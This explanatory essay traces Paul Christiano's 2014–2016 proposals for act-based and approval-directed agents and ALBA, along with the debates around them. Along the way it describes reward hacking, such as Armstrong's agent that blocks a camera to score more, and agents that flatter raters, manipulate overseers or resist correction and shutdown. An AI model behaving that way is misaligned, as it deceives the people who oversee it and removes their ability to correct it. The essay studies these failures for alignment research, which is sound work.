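# Act-based agents and the ALBA bootstrapping scheme, 2015 to 2016, and how their assumptions compare with large pretrained models

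## What problem were these proposals meant to solve?

An act-based agent is a proposed kind of AI system that chooses each action according to what its user would want it to do now. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term in 2015. In February 2016 he proposed ALBA ("algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization"), a scheme in which each agent helps people supervise a slightly stronger successor. Both belong to what researchers now call AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their users intend. Christiano called his own part of it "AI control".

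Both proposals arose from the worry that, although engineers can train a machine to score well on many things they can measure, much of what people want from a machine is hard to measure.

### Learning from labels and learning from reward

In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, such as thousands of photographs, each labelled with the object it shows. The program guesses a label, compares it with the right one, and adjusts its internal numbers so that its next guess on a similar photograph is closer. After enough examples it can label photographs that nobody has labelled, but people must first know the right answers for the examples it learns from.

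Reinforcement learning drops that requirement. An agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores how things are going. An episode is one complete run, for instance a single game from first move to last. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions, and training means playing many episodes and shifting the policy toward actions that led to high reward. If r_t is the reward at step t of an episode with T steps, the algorithm searches for the policy π that makes

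J(π) = E_π[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T]

as large as possible, where E_π is the average over episodes played with that policy. Nobody needs to know the winning moves. Somebody does need to write down the reward, and outside games that can be the hard part.

### When the measure and the wish come apart

Christiano's ALBA post uses traffic routing and reported user satisfaction as examples. A city can measure travel times, and an algorithm that cuts them will probably please most residents. But residents also care about things the reward leaves out, such as quiet streets around a school. A router that saved eight seconds by sending lorries past the school would be rewarded for it. Reported satisfaction is a worse measure because the system can influence the person reporting it. If a company trains an assistant on its users' ratings, the ratings will go up. Some of the rise will come from better help,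 but some may come from flattery or from mistakes that users never discover.

This problem gets worse as the agent becomes more skilled. The measured reward of an action a is r(a) = v(a) + e(a), where v is the action's actual value to the user and e is the measurement error. An agent that compares a handful of ordinary actions will mostly choose well, since the errors on those actions tend to be small. An agent that can search through millions of strange actions is far more likely to find one with a huge positive e. Because it takes the action with the highest r, it will choose that one even if v is terrible.

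In September 2015, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, devised a toy example in which an agent moves six blocks around a five-by-seven grid. The agent earns reward for each block it pushes into a hole, but its designers want only one block in the hole, so a camera watching the bottom row ends the run once it detects a block there. An agent that plans far enough ahead can park one block in the camera's line of sight, push others into the hole behind it, and collect reward for each. Trained systems have found similar loopholes, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites cases of agents exploiting bugs in their simulators. Earning high reward in a way the designers did not want is usually called reward hacking.

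Christiano (2016) observed in *How common is imitation?* that outside very simple and well-defined domains, researchers already found it hard to define a reward that would produce the behaviour they wanted, so they put real effort into "reward engineering".

### Goal-directed agents

Most writing on AI safety at the time assumed a goal-directed agent, meaning a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome it is built to bring about. The usual formal version has a utility function U, which gives every outcome o a number, and the agent takes the action

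a* = argmax_a Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o),

that is, the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by how likely each one is. This is the design that Christiano set against his own in *Abstract approval-direction*: formulate a suitable U, then build an agent that tries to maximise it.

There were decent reasons for the assumption. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, safety researchers in the 2000s took up decision theory and Bayesian probability, much as AI research in general was coming to model its systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. Christiano also accepted a commercial reason, which is that a machine that can work out how to reach an outcome saves its owner from having to decide each step. And many of these writers had very capable systems in mind. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*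 (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, starts from a system that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field and would probably devise its own strategies for controlling its surroundings. Nobody can write out the steps for such a system in advance, so it was natural to ask what goal it should have. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which *Timeline of AI safety* places between July and September 2014, brought this picture to a much wider audience.

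A flaw in the measure is harder to repair when the agent is goal-directed. Taylor (2016), a later MIRI agenda, restates an argument that Steve Omohundro made in 2008. Even without malice or a survival instinct, a capable agent with almost any objective has reason to avoid destruction and to stop people from redirecting it, since a destroyed or redirected agent would no longer achieve the objective. It also has reason to acquire resources, use them more efficiently and improve its own reasoning, because these help with nearly every goal.

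Some researchers hoped to avoid this by leaving the agent unsure of its goal, so that it would defer to the people who know it. Taylor grants that such an agent might be very careful around its operators, but points out that the old incentives return as soon as it becomes confident in a wrong goal. In her example, a system concludes that people ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure, and might then gather as many resources as it can to put as many people as possible on opiates.

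Researchers usually asked how to choose an agent's utility function correctly, or how to keep the agent correctable when that function is wrong. Christiano asked whether a useful agent needs a utility function over outcomes at all.

### What machines could do in 2014 to 2016

The AI systems of 2015 and 2016 were impressive but narrow. Deep neural networks, programs with many layers of adjustable numbers, had become the dominant method for labelling images after 2012 and were starting to become so for translation. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in January 2014, had an algorithm called DQN that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Everitt and Hutter (2018) note in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that DQN outperformed humans on most of these games. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee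 Sedol in March 2016, a few weeks after Christiano published ALBA.

Christiano thought his colleagues in AI safety had a skewed view of this because reinforcement learning was so prominent in their thinking. Most working systems copied people. Object recognition systems copied labellers, translation systems copied translators, and voice transcription systems copied transcribers. Reinforcement learning itself was the most notable exception to him. Game-playing programs were another, since games have their own objectives, though Christiano could point to a recent result on playing Go by copying experts.

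Nobody yet had a broadly capable language model. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of mostly human-made data before being trained for a task, had not yet produced a system that a user could ask in plain English, "Would my boss be happy with this?" In December 2014, Christiano imagined a black box that could assign a probability to any English sentence. He treated this as the easy case for his proposals, and a module that could handle only exact mathematical statements as the hard case. He expected reality to fall somewhere between the two. He also conceded that data of the form "X leads to Y" was much more plentiful than data of the form "the user approves of X", so approval might be harder for a system to learn than consequences.

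He also did not assume that deep learning would get very far. In *Recent AI safety work*, a roundup of his first posts, he proposed asking whether deep learning architectures could predictably yield safe AI if they could reach human-level performance. He called the assumption that they could reach it "highly improbable", but thought the question was worth studying anyway. He was therefore trying to cover several possible kinds of future AI with these proposals, and did not particularly expect the kind that arrived.

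### Christiano's target

Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records a conversation with Christiano that spring, before safety was his job. He finished his doctorate in 2017 and went on to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In 2015 his main outlet was "AI control", a Medium blog whose contents he describes in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems".

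The blog had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit. In January 2015 the institute had held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on AI research. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) argue at length for the research the institute wanted in a companion paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that on 1 July 2015 the institute picked 37 teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project.

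Christiano's share was small, a recommended $50,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). His project summary argued that autonomous goal-directed systems need little human involvement but could be dangerous if the goal is wrong. Having a person control every decision is safer, but it becomes more limiting and expensive as the machines improve. He proposed to study something in between, where what the operator *would have done* shapes the system's behaviour even though the operator usually takes no part. He noted that the system might predict the operator wrongly and do harm, and that the operator might have no useful opinion on matters too complex to reason about unaided.

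The word "efficient" is important in the blog's description. Christiano (2017), in the January slides *Scalable AI control*, draws the target as a diagram. Ingredients such as a learning algorithm go into a "benchmark AI", whatever capable system people would build if they ignored alignment. The same ingredients should also go into an "aligned analog". Three question marks between the ingredients and the aligned analog represent the research problem. The analog has to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and both have to stay true as the ingredients improve.

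Christiano cares about efficiency because developers compete. Everyone can use an aligned system that costs almost nothing extra, but if it costs much more, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. Society then faces a legal and political problem, and Christiano adds that its difficulty depends on how close engineers came to eliminating the extra cost. As an invented example, an aligned system that costs 5 percent more to run might survive in an open market or need only light regulation, whereas one that costs ten times as much would need strict rules enforced worldwide.

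Christiano called a scheme "scalable" if it keeps working as its ingredients improve. Many safety measures work while the machine is weaker than the person watching it but fail once it is stronger. The slides illustrate the requirement with a few lines of code that import a reinforcement learning algorithm from a module called "capabilities" and then define a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent". Anyone who invents a better algorithm should be able to swap it in without changing the rest. Christiano noted that each possible kind of AI poses a different version of the problem. ALBA deals with model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns which actions lead to reward without building an explicit model of how the world responds.

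This target is demanding, quite possibly too demanding. An aligned system presumably contains something its rival doesn't need, such as a channel for human judgment, and that extra part takes work to design, maintain and secure. The phrase "nearly as efficient" allows for a modest amount of extra work, but it rules out any scheme in which a person has to approve every decision or in which the machine is kept safe by being kept weak.

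### The posts and their dates

Christiano developed these ideas publicly over about sixteen months and changed his mind along the way, so the order in which he published them matters. Most of the exact dates for 2015 and 2016 come from the bibliography in Taylor. The acknowledgements there credit Christiano with many of that agenda's initial ideas.

- 1 December 2014: "Approval-directed agents"
- 21 December 2014: "Approval-directed bootstrapping"
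- About September 2015: *Against mimicry*
- 19 September 2015: "Mimicry and meeting halfway"
- Autumn 2015: "Act-based agents"
- 28 November 2015: "Abstract approval-direction"
- 5 December 2015: "Scalable AI control", a post with the same title as the later slides
- 21 February 2016: "Approval-directed algorithm learning"
- February 2016: the ALBA proposal
- 1 April 2016: "The informed oversight problem"

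The best estimate for the date of "Act-based agents" is autumn 2015, some months before ALBA. This is inferred from the index of the blog, where Christiano placed the post directly before "Abstract approval-direction" and seven places after "Mimicry and meeting halfway". That position would date it between 19 September and 28 November 2015, but the index is only roughly chronological, since "Scalable AI control", from December, is listed well above all three. A copy of the blog's front page was last edited on 2 February 2016, which is consistent with a 2015 date but doesn't prove it.

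## What is an act-based agent, and how does it choose?

An act-based agent serves its user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what the user wants done next as a step toward larger aims. If the user asks for a meeting on Tuesday, the agent works on arranging it, even though the user wants the meeting for the sake of a project and probably wants the project for the sake of something else. Christiano got the name from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and planned to use it until he heard a better one.

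By then he had already described three designs that fit:

- An approval-directed agent takes the action that it expects its overseer to rate highest. The overseer is the person, or person with AI help, whose judgment trains or guides the agent. In simple cases this is the user.
- An imitation learner does what it predicts the user would do, or would tell it to do. The translation systems that Christiano pointed to are an example.
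- A narrow value learner infers the user's immediate subgoals and serves those.

Christiano's post *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* mentions a user who wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. Suppose this user, Dana, needs an hour with two colleagues. An approval-directed agent might draft twenty invitations, predict how Dana would score each one if she looked at it carefully, and send the one with the highest predicted score. An imitation learner would predict the invitation Dana would write herself and send that, so if she always proposes two o'clock, it would too. A narrow value learner would work out that she wants Tuesday and doesn't want anyone to rearrange their day, then search the calendars for a slot that satisfies both. It might choose eleven, which Dana would not have thought of because she hadn't checked the calendars.

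On a task this easy, all three designs might well send the same invitation. Their differences matter more when the machine's abilities differ from the person's, which is a problem especially for copying. Some researchers later treated the first two designs as kinds of narrow value learning, since an agent can hardly copy or please someone well without learning their subgoals.

The same post contrasts the act-based agent with an "ambitious" value learner, which learns what Dana wants over the very long term. That system could keep pursuing her goals after her death. While she was alive, it might spend months or years pursuing subgoals quite different from hers because it had calculated that they served her real aims better. For example, it might cancel the meeting because it judged the project a poor use of her life. An act-based agent doesn't do this, although it may correct what Dana would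 recognise as mistakes.

### The approval rule

Christiano worked out the approval-directed design in the most detail. In *Approval directed agents*, his first post on the subject, a person called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If R_H(a) is the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give action a after long consideration, the rule is

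a* = argmax_a E[R_H(a)],

where E averages over Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say. If Arthur's model gives a 70 percent chance that Hugh would rate an action 0.8 and a 30 percent chance that he would rate it 0.4, the expected rating is 0.68.

Arthur usually predicts how Hugh would rate an action instead of asking him, so Hugh can oversee a hundred Arthurs without being present. The imagined Hugh can also have far more time for each decision than the real Hugh, as well as assistants, fast computers and hindsight.

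The goal-directed rule relied on the agent's own forecast P and a utility function U. Neither appears in the approval rule. Outcomes still count, because Christiano wants Hugh to give higher ratings to actions that he expects to have better consequences. But now Hugh does the forecasting. If he rates each action by its expected utility, using his own beliefs P_H and his own values U_H (scaled to run from 0 to 1), Arthur's rule becomes

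a* = argmax_a E[Σ_o P_H(o | a) · U_H(o)].

Suppose Arthur has strong evidence that an odd-looking supplier is the best one, but Hugh would still think the supplier was a fraud after studying the matter at length. A goal-directed agent with exactly Hugh's values would sign the contract, but Arthur would not. The two agents would make the same choice if Hugh's study would uncover all of Arthur's evidence and he would weigh it the same way.

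The rule must also specify which version of Hugh does the judging, since some actions would change him. Christiano gave an example in which action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, while Hugh always rates another action, Y, 0.1 higher than X. Suppose Hugh currently rates X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6. An agent that maximizes the rating Hugh actually enters after the action picks X, because X would get 0.7 and Y only 0.6. Arthur compares the ratings that the same version of Hugh would give both actions. Y rates higher with both the current Hugh (0.6 to 0.5) and the more generous Hugh (0.8 to 0.7), so Arthur picks Y.

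A 2026 post, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, discusses a similar point from the researcher Abram Demski. If the current human judges each plan, a plan to brainwash that human generally scores badly, even though the brainwashed human would later praise it. But if the altered Hugh would reverse the ranking, Arthur's choice depends on how likely it thinks the alteration is, and Christiano admitted it was hard to know what would happen then.

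*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the rule into a training procedure with two learning algorithms, A and B. Each time the system must act, A proposes an action. In 99 cases out of 100, the system carries it out. In the remaining case, B may challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system carries it out and B scores 0. If B challenges it, a human operator examines the proposal with the help of more approval-directed agents. The operator gives A +1 or −1 for the proposal, and B +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate. The system then discards the proposal, and A proposes another.

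If the operator agrees with a challenge with probability p, B's expected score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so B gains from challenging only when p is above one half. Out of 10,000 actions, roughly 100 would go to B, and the operator would see only the ones B challenged. This saves a lot of labour and still shapes the actions that nobody reviews, because training pushes A to choose each action a as if someone were going to score it. In effect, A maximises E[score | the operator reviews a].

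### How should the overseer rate?

If Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings exactly, only their order would matter, and Arthur would do whatever Hugh would have told it to. Usually Arthur is unsure of the ratings, so their sizes matter too.

*Approval directed agents* shows this with a bridge. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across, and estimates a 1 percent chance that the bridge will collapse. It also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh follows the simplest possible policy, which is to rate the best action 1 and everything else 0. If the bridge is sound, crossing is best. If it is about to collapse, the detour is best. Arthur therefore calculates

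- crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

and drives onto the bridge. Hugh, of course, would never want anyone to take a 1 percent risk of death to save a few minutes. His ratings went wrong because they recorded only which action was best. A needless detour got the same 0 as a fatal crossing.

One remedy is for Hugh to ignore what he alone knows and reward the best choice given what Arthur knew. The detour then earns 1 even if the bridge was safe, and crossing earns 1 only if Arthur had good reason to think the bridge was safe. Hugh has to understand what Arthur knew to rate this way.

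Hugh can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result is. Suppose he rates a collapse 0, a detour 0.999 and a safe crossing 1. With a 1 percent risk of collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. The detour is rated 0.999 whether or not the bridge is sound, so Arthur takes it. These ratings make a collapse a thousand times as bad as a detour, so Arthur would cross only if the chance of collapse were below 0.1 percent. If Hugh had rated the detour 0.98, Arthur would still have crossed at a 1 percent risk.

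Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both. An overseer who only ranks actions leaves out the information that an uncertain agent needs to handle risk. Christiano also suggested that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur stop and ask him, even when Arthur thinks it already knows the answer. Otherwise Arthur would ask only when it was unsure, and not in the dangerous cases where it was confident but wrong.

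### How narrow is "narrow"?

"What the user wants done next" is less clear than it seems. Christiano illustrated the problem with a chess-playing machine. As its user, he could have a preference about the move itself (castling looks best), about its consequences (he doesn't want to lose the bishop) or about the result of the game (he wants to win). He might also want people to respect his research team and, more broadly, to have a fulfilling life. Each of these preferences is broader than the one before, and it is hard to see where an act-based agent turns into a goal-directed one. Winning is an instrumental preference for somebody who wants respect, yet a program that picks moves to maximise its chance of winning is a textbook goal-directed agent.

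Hugh could also rate smaller decisions. Besides the moves a program plays, he could rate how it thinks, such as which line of play it examines next. Christiano liked this idea because the imagined Hugh could consider billions of tiny decisions in depth, and the resulting system might be much smarter than Hugh. But a computer cannot check whether Hugh would approve of every step. Checking whether he would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another itself requires moving numbers around, so at that level the program just executes its next instruction.

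People also mix judgments about individual actions with judgments about outcomes. Christiano noted that when he asks what he wants a piece of code to do next, he very often asks what he wants the end result to be.

He admitted that he didn't know exactly what "narrow" meant, which differences along the scale mattered, or at what scales an agent could learn preferences and survive errors in them. This is a serious gap in the definition, because his claims about safety and usefulness depend on preferences being narrow enough that mistakes do little harm but broad enough to get difficult things done. Without a boundary, nobody can check that the same preferences meet both conditions.

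### An agent with its user's foresight

Chess also shows the approach's main weakness. A chess program should play good moves, but Arthur plays moves that Hugh would consider good. If Arthur sees that a queen sacrifice wins in fifteen moves, but Hugh would still call it a blunder after long study, Arthur won't play it. *Approval directed agents* describes the limit as the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's.

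All three designs have only as much foresight as the user, which Christiano regarded as a fundamental drawback. He thought this limit was also, in a sense, why they were robust, but it meant that users would have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their machines. He offered three reasons why that might be a realistic goal.

An operator evaluating a proposal can use any technology she has, including other act-based agents. The hope is that, with enough help from such agents, she can evaluate the proposal as well as if she were as smart as they are. *Concrete approval-directed agents* calls this "efficacy". A related hope, "explicability", is that AI systems can explain their choices nearly as well as they can make them. Christiano knew that this was a lot to ask, because it seemed much easier to train an agent to fly a drone well than to build one that could explain to an operator why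 a particular motor action was right at a given moment.

People can also be slower than the machine. Christiano thought it would be fine if a person needed a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds. A person who spends two eight-hour days on a five-second decision is 11,520 times slower than the machine, which is practical if people review very few decisions. But extra time helps only if the person can eventually follow the reasoning, and the example of the sacrificed queen shows that this isn't guaranteed.

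Finally, users can hand the job to people they trust, such as engineers at Google, as they already do with other technology. This is plausible, but it changes whose judgment the agent follows. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who questioned Christiano's proposals closely, observed in his *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019) that such a system would serve the combined preferences of the end user, the developer and even law enforcement. (IDA, "iterated distillation and amplification", is the successor to ALBA.) He concluded that it was very misleading to say that the user controls it.

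Christiano also argued that the overseer needs less wisdom than one might fear. In *Abstract approval-direction*, an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh, the overseer, only has to know which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think. If that evidence makes box A 70 percent likely, Hugh will approve of box A once he has absorbed the same evidence, even if the diamond turns out to be in box B. So to guide an AI's action well, the overseer has to know everything the AI knows, but doesn't need to know more. The designer of a utility function might have to judge whole futures, which could require knowledge that humanity doesn't yet have.

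That standard would be easy to meet while the AI knows little, but it gets harder to meet as the AI improves. The 2026 post gives the example of an AI that, while inventing nanotechnology, considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase its supervisor has never heard. A learned copy of that supervisor has no sensible way to score the plan. The post rejects Christiano's solutions to this problem and offers no alternative.

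Christiano didn't expect people to keep up forever. He wanted an arrangement that would last until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than in 2015. He expected all contemporary thinking about AI to be obsolete by then.

### Preferences on reflection

In 2019 Dai and several others pressed Christiano on what he meant by "short-term preferences". Christiano had said he meant something more like "make me money, and then make sure I stay in control of the company" than "start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Dai replied that this was much broader than scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. He suspected that the vague term let Christiano rely on narrow preferences when he argued for safety and on broad ones when he argued that his agents could compete.

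Christiano answered that the three original designs were never supposed to exceed their overseer. He saw them as components for training a more capable agent, which would learn from a smarter overseer. He added that by "preferences" he usually meant what a person would want *on reflection*. A short-term preference on reflection is what the person would want to happen in the near future if they had a long time to think about it.

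A commenter on Dai's list illustrated the difference with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. Its long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the next move that its neural network immediately suggests. Its short-term preference on reflection is the next move it chooses after searching through a huge number of continuations, which can differ from the network's immediate suggestion.

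Another participant asked whether an agent that serves short-term preferences would have to offer people sweets, since they enjoy the taste and refuse only because of later consequences. Christiano explained that it would not, because he ranks near-term events largely by what they lead to, so his short-term preferences already include the reasons for refusing.

The approval rule works quite differently if it uses the ratings Hugh would give on the spot rather than on reflection. Suppose Dana asks for Tuesday but has forgotten that it is a public holiday where one of her colleagues lives. An agent that serves her preferences as she states them books Tuesday. An agent that serves her preferences on reflection points out the holiday or suggests Monday. Another commenter on Dai's list wrote that such an agent may reasonably respond "No, don't take this action", because Dana is mistaken about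 her own short-term preference.

Reflection matters even more for a preference such as staying in control. If a system is too complicated for Dana to tell whether she controls it, an agent could make her feel in control just by reassuring her. On reflection, she wants to actually be in control. Christiano argued that preferences of this kind make sense only when understood as what a person would want on reflection.

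But the agent now has to work out what Dana would think, and it can get that wrong. Dai pointed out that an agent might correctly learn that its user currently wants it to be corrigible (to let people correct it or switch it off) and still resist, because it infers, rightly or wrongly, that the user would want something else on reflection. An agent that took the stated preference at face value would shut down when told to. Christiano accepted that designers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even where people would not choose it on reflection.

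Dai thought "act-based" had once meant a simpler AI that tries to act as a person would, but had since changed meaning. That is only partly right, at least for approval-directed agents. The 2014 rule already depended on what Hugh would say after considering an action at length, and the 2015 version included the words "upon reflection". The narrow value learner fits Dai's account better, since Christiano had limited it to correcting errors that the user would recognise.

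None of this settles how much reflection is enough. In 2014 Christiano worried that thinking for a very long time might change the imagined Hugh's priorities, so that he cared less about the real world or became convinced he was living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. By 2019 he was using "preferences on reflection" to mean a person's actual preferences, though he allowed that perhaps no process of reflection would reliably reveal them. For example, a person who reflected for long enough might end up selfish and opposed to what they value now.

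## Is serving short-term preferences safer than pursuing a goal?

Christiano thought act-based agents would be safer mainly because they could misunderstand people quite badly and still behave acceptably. Many writers on AI risk feared that goal-directed agents with similar misunderstandings would not. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* calls the reasoning behind this fear the "Misspecified Goal Argument", which holds that very intelligent systems can make long-term plans, so a system whose goal is even slightly wrong will end up working against people.

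### The robustness argument

Christiano made his case in "Act-based agents", a post that also appeared on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. Broken into steps, it goes like this:

1. An agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that a user would not approve of being killed. The same understanding shows that the user would not tell the agent to do it, and that it would not help with anything the user wants done next. So all three designs avoid it.
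2. An agent whose model of people is wrong, but roughly in the right area, will also predict that users want it to ask them what to do and not to manipulate them.
3. An agent that asks and doesn't manipulate gives its user the chance to correct its other mistakes.
4. Agents that start out with different mistakes therefore end up in the same place.

Christiano pictured the right interpretation of human preferences as a point surrounded by a "massive crater" of interpretations that lead to good-enough behaviour, so designers only have to land somewhere in the crater. He thought a really bad outcome would require them to get the model of people badly wrong or, more likely, to get something wrong in the underlying framework.

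Suppose Dana's scheduling agent wrongly believes that she likes 7 a.m. meetings. It proposes seven, she objects, and it proposes ten. If the agent were instead built to maximise the number of meetings she holds, her objection would be an obstacle, and a clever enough agent would look for ways around it.

Hardly anyone would dispute that a crude model of people is enough to rule out killing them. Manipulation is harder to rule out because people disagree about what counts. An agent would need to know Dana quite well to predict whether she would object to a one-sided summary, for example. Correction also works only for mistakes that she notices and can undo. If the agent deletes her only copy of a contract, she can't get it back by correcting the agent afterwards.

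### Lock-in and graceful failure

Christiano had already made a related point in *Approval directed agents*. Designers of a goal-directed AI may have to make some permanent decisions. If they give it the wrong goal, it might never correct the mistake by itself. The same could happen with a bad decision rule, bad starting beliefs or a bad way of handling infinite quantities. Christiano also worried that designers might lock in other things without noticing.

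An approval-directed agent commits its designers to very little. When the agent, Arthur, meets a situation that nobody foresaw, it does what its overseer, Hugh, would most approve of, so nobody has to decide in advance. If Hugh wants, Arthur will also look for flaws in its own design, and it can change its reasoning or even its overseer. Arthur will change how it makes decisions, and so stop being approval-directed, only if Hugh would approve. The risk of lock-in remains, because Hugh could carelessly approve a change that nobody can reverse.

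Christiano also claimed that approval-direction seems to "fail gracefully". In his example, Hugh feels apathetic and evaluates proposals only superficially. Arthur then does sloppy work rather than energetically pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values, and people soon notice, unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that hide the problem. A system with the wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem, since people would otherwise fix it. If Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expected, the only harm is that some of its intelligence goes unused.

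The example of the apathetic Hugh is convincing only if Arthur considers fairly ordinary actions. If Arthur searches more widely, it may find an action that Hugh's careless ratings badly overvalue, and the result could be much worse than sloppy work.

### Would the agent generalise badly?

Yudkowsky rejected the robustness argument. In a comment under his Arbital post, Christiano reported Yudkowsky's objection that a system learning to predict people might generalise that they take and approve of whatever action maximises expected utility, for some learned notion of utility. The learned values and beliefs would differ somewhat from real human ones. In some unusual situation, the action that scores best by the learned values might be to kill the users or do something else irreversible, and the agent would then predict that people approve of it.

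Christiano was "not impressed". He argued that such a prediction would be wrong and would look "comically bad" to a human. He thought the real issue was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He allowed that people might find this easy only because they are humans predicting other humans, but he still thought it was pretty easy to predict that people generally don't endorse actions that leave them dead.

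The approval rule gives some protection here because ratings run only from 0 to 1. Suppose Arthur is choosing between a drastic plan and a modest one, and has two theories about Hugh. On the ordinary theory, Hugh would rate the drastic plan 0 and the modest plan 0.8. On the utility-maximising theory, he would rate them 1 and 0.5. If Arthur gives the utility-maximising theory a 10 percent chance, the drastic plan has an expected rating of 0.1 and the modest plan 0.77. Arthur would choose the drastic plan only if he thought that theory was more than about 62 percent likely. An agent that maximised an unbounded utility could choose it at a much smaller probability, if the imagined payoff were large enough.

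But this helps only if Arthur still takes the ordinary theory seriously, and both theories might fit everything Hugh has ever said or done, differing only in what they predict for situations that have never come up. Christiano and Yudkowsky's underlying disagreement was about how learning systems generalise to new situations, and in 2015 neither had a system on which to test it.

### Searching for the highest rating

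Ryan Carey, who also commented on Arbital, accepted the robustness argument for agents that act roughly as people do. If an agent draws its actions from the range of things people do, then actions close to good ones will probably be good too. But an approval-directed agent instead searches for the action with the highest expected rating, and Carey thought this would bring back the problem of extreme, unforeseen and possibly catastrophic solutions.

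Suppose one possible action in a million is harmful but would fool Hugh into giving it a top rating. An agent that considers twenty ordinary drafts has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of coming across one. An agent that considers ten million will find about ten, and will have no reason to prefer an honest action with a slightly lower rating.

Carey mentioned "quantilizing" as an alternative. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a person might plausibly take and picks one at random from, say, the best 1 percent. This makes any given action at most a hundred times as likely as it would be for the person. If the person had a one in a million chance of choosing a disastrous action, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. However, it usually doesn't choose the very best action.

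Arbital's *In defense of maximization* addresses the same worry for a system whose operator reviews only a few of its actions. It grants that approval is just a proxy for good consequences, but concludes that the concerns about maximising it "probably aren't deal-breakers".

*Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice's wiki notes on the debate, collects some of Christiano's replies over the years to doubts of this kind. One is that obviously catastrophic actions will look bad to the overseer. That is true, but Carey worried about catastrophes that look fine. Another is that the overseer should be much smarter than the agent it is training, which would make tricks easier to spot. Whether a scheme like ALBA can keep the overseer smarter than the agent is a separate and harder question.

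### Persuasion and bad judgment

A commenter in a 2016 discussion of act-based and goal-directed systems argued that approval is a poor target because an AI that optimises for it tends toward "marketing worlds", outcomes designed to look good to whoever is judging them. The commenter thought such an AI would have less incentive than a goal-directed one to take over the world, but might create something like an extremely efficient "memetic virus", an idea that spreads because it is persuasive.

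Christiano's rule that the same version of Hugh must rate every action does not prevent this. Hugh still has to look at a proposal to rate it, and if the proposal is a very skillfully misleading report, it can deceive the imagined Hugh as he reads it.

The same commenter compared serving people's short-term preferences to giving an ape access to the control panel for nuclear missiles, because people are so unreliable. The commenter thought it might be an acceptable way to hold off more dangerous AI for a while, but was unlikely to end well. Christiano also meant the arrangement to be temporary, but he wanted agents to follow people's considered judgments rather than their passing wishes. The commenter also objected that a plan's consequences matter more than who approved it. Christiano answered that people mostly decide whether to approve a plan by judging its consequences.

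People make terrible decisions without AI, so it seems unfair to blame act-based agents for every foolish decision their users make. But an agent that faithfully carries out a foolish decision lets its user do more damage, more quickly, than the user could alone.

### Goals on the inside

An agent could also be approval-directed in its actions but goal-directed internally. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide which calculations to carry out, and it might choose them with the goal of predicting accurately. IssaRice describes a more alarming version, in which the best way to find highly rated actions involves creating goal-seeking processes inside the agent that eventually overpower the rest of it.

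Christiano's answer was to supervise the internal steps too. Arthur would carry out a calculation because Hugh would rate that choice highly, not because it helps with the prediction. If Hugh's judgments are coherent, a series of steps he approves of should produce behaviour he approves of.

Christiano thought the result might even be better than an agent that maximises approval of its final actions. Suppose Hugh would rate a certain contract highly only because he doesn't understand it. An agent that searches every possible contract for the highest rating may well find that one. But if Hugh would also have to approve of the search, Arthur has no approved reason to look for contracts that confuse Hugh. This is probably Christiano's best reply to Carey, since it limits how the agent searches as well as what it chooses.

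It is also hard to engineer, because developers have to build the agent out of steps that a person could examine and rate. Christiano recognised that some methods would not allow this. If developers search through possible agents and keep whichever behaves best in tests, they have very little control over what goes on inside, and an agent that earned approval in the tests might not seek it elsewhere. He compared this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, although humans don't reliably try to have as many as possible. He thought developers were unlikely to build a whole agent this way, though they might well use the method for components, such as a neural network that recognises objects.

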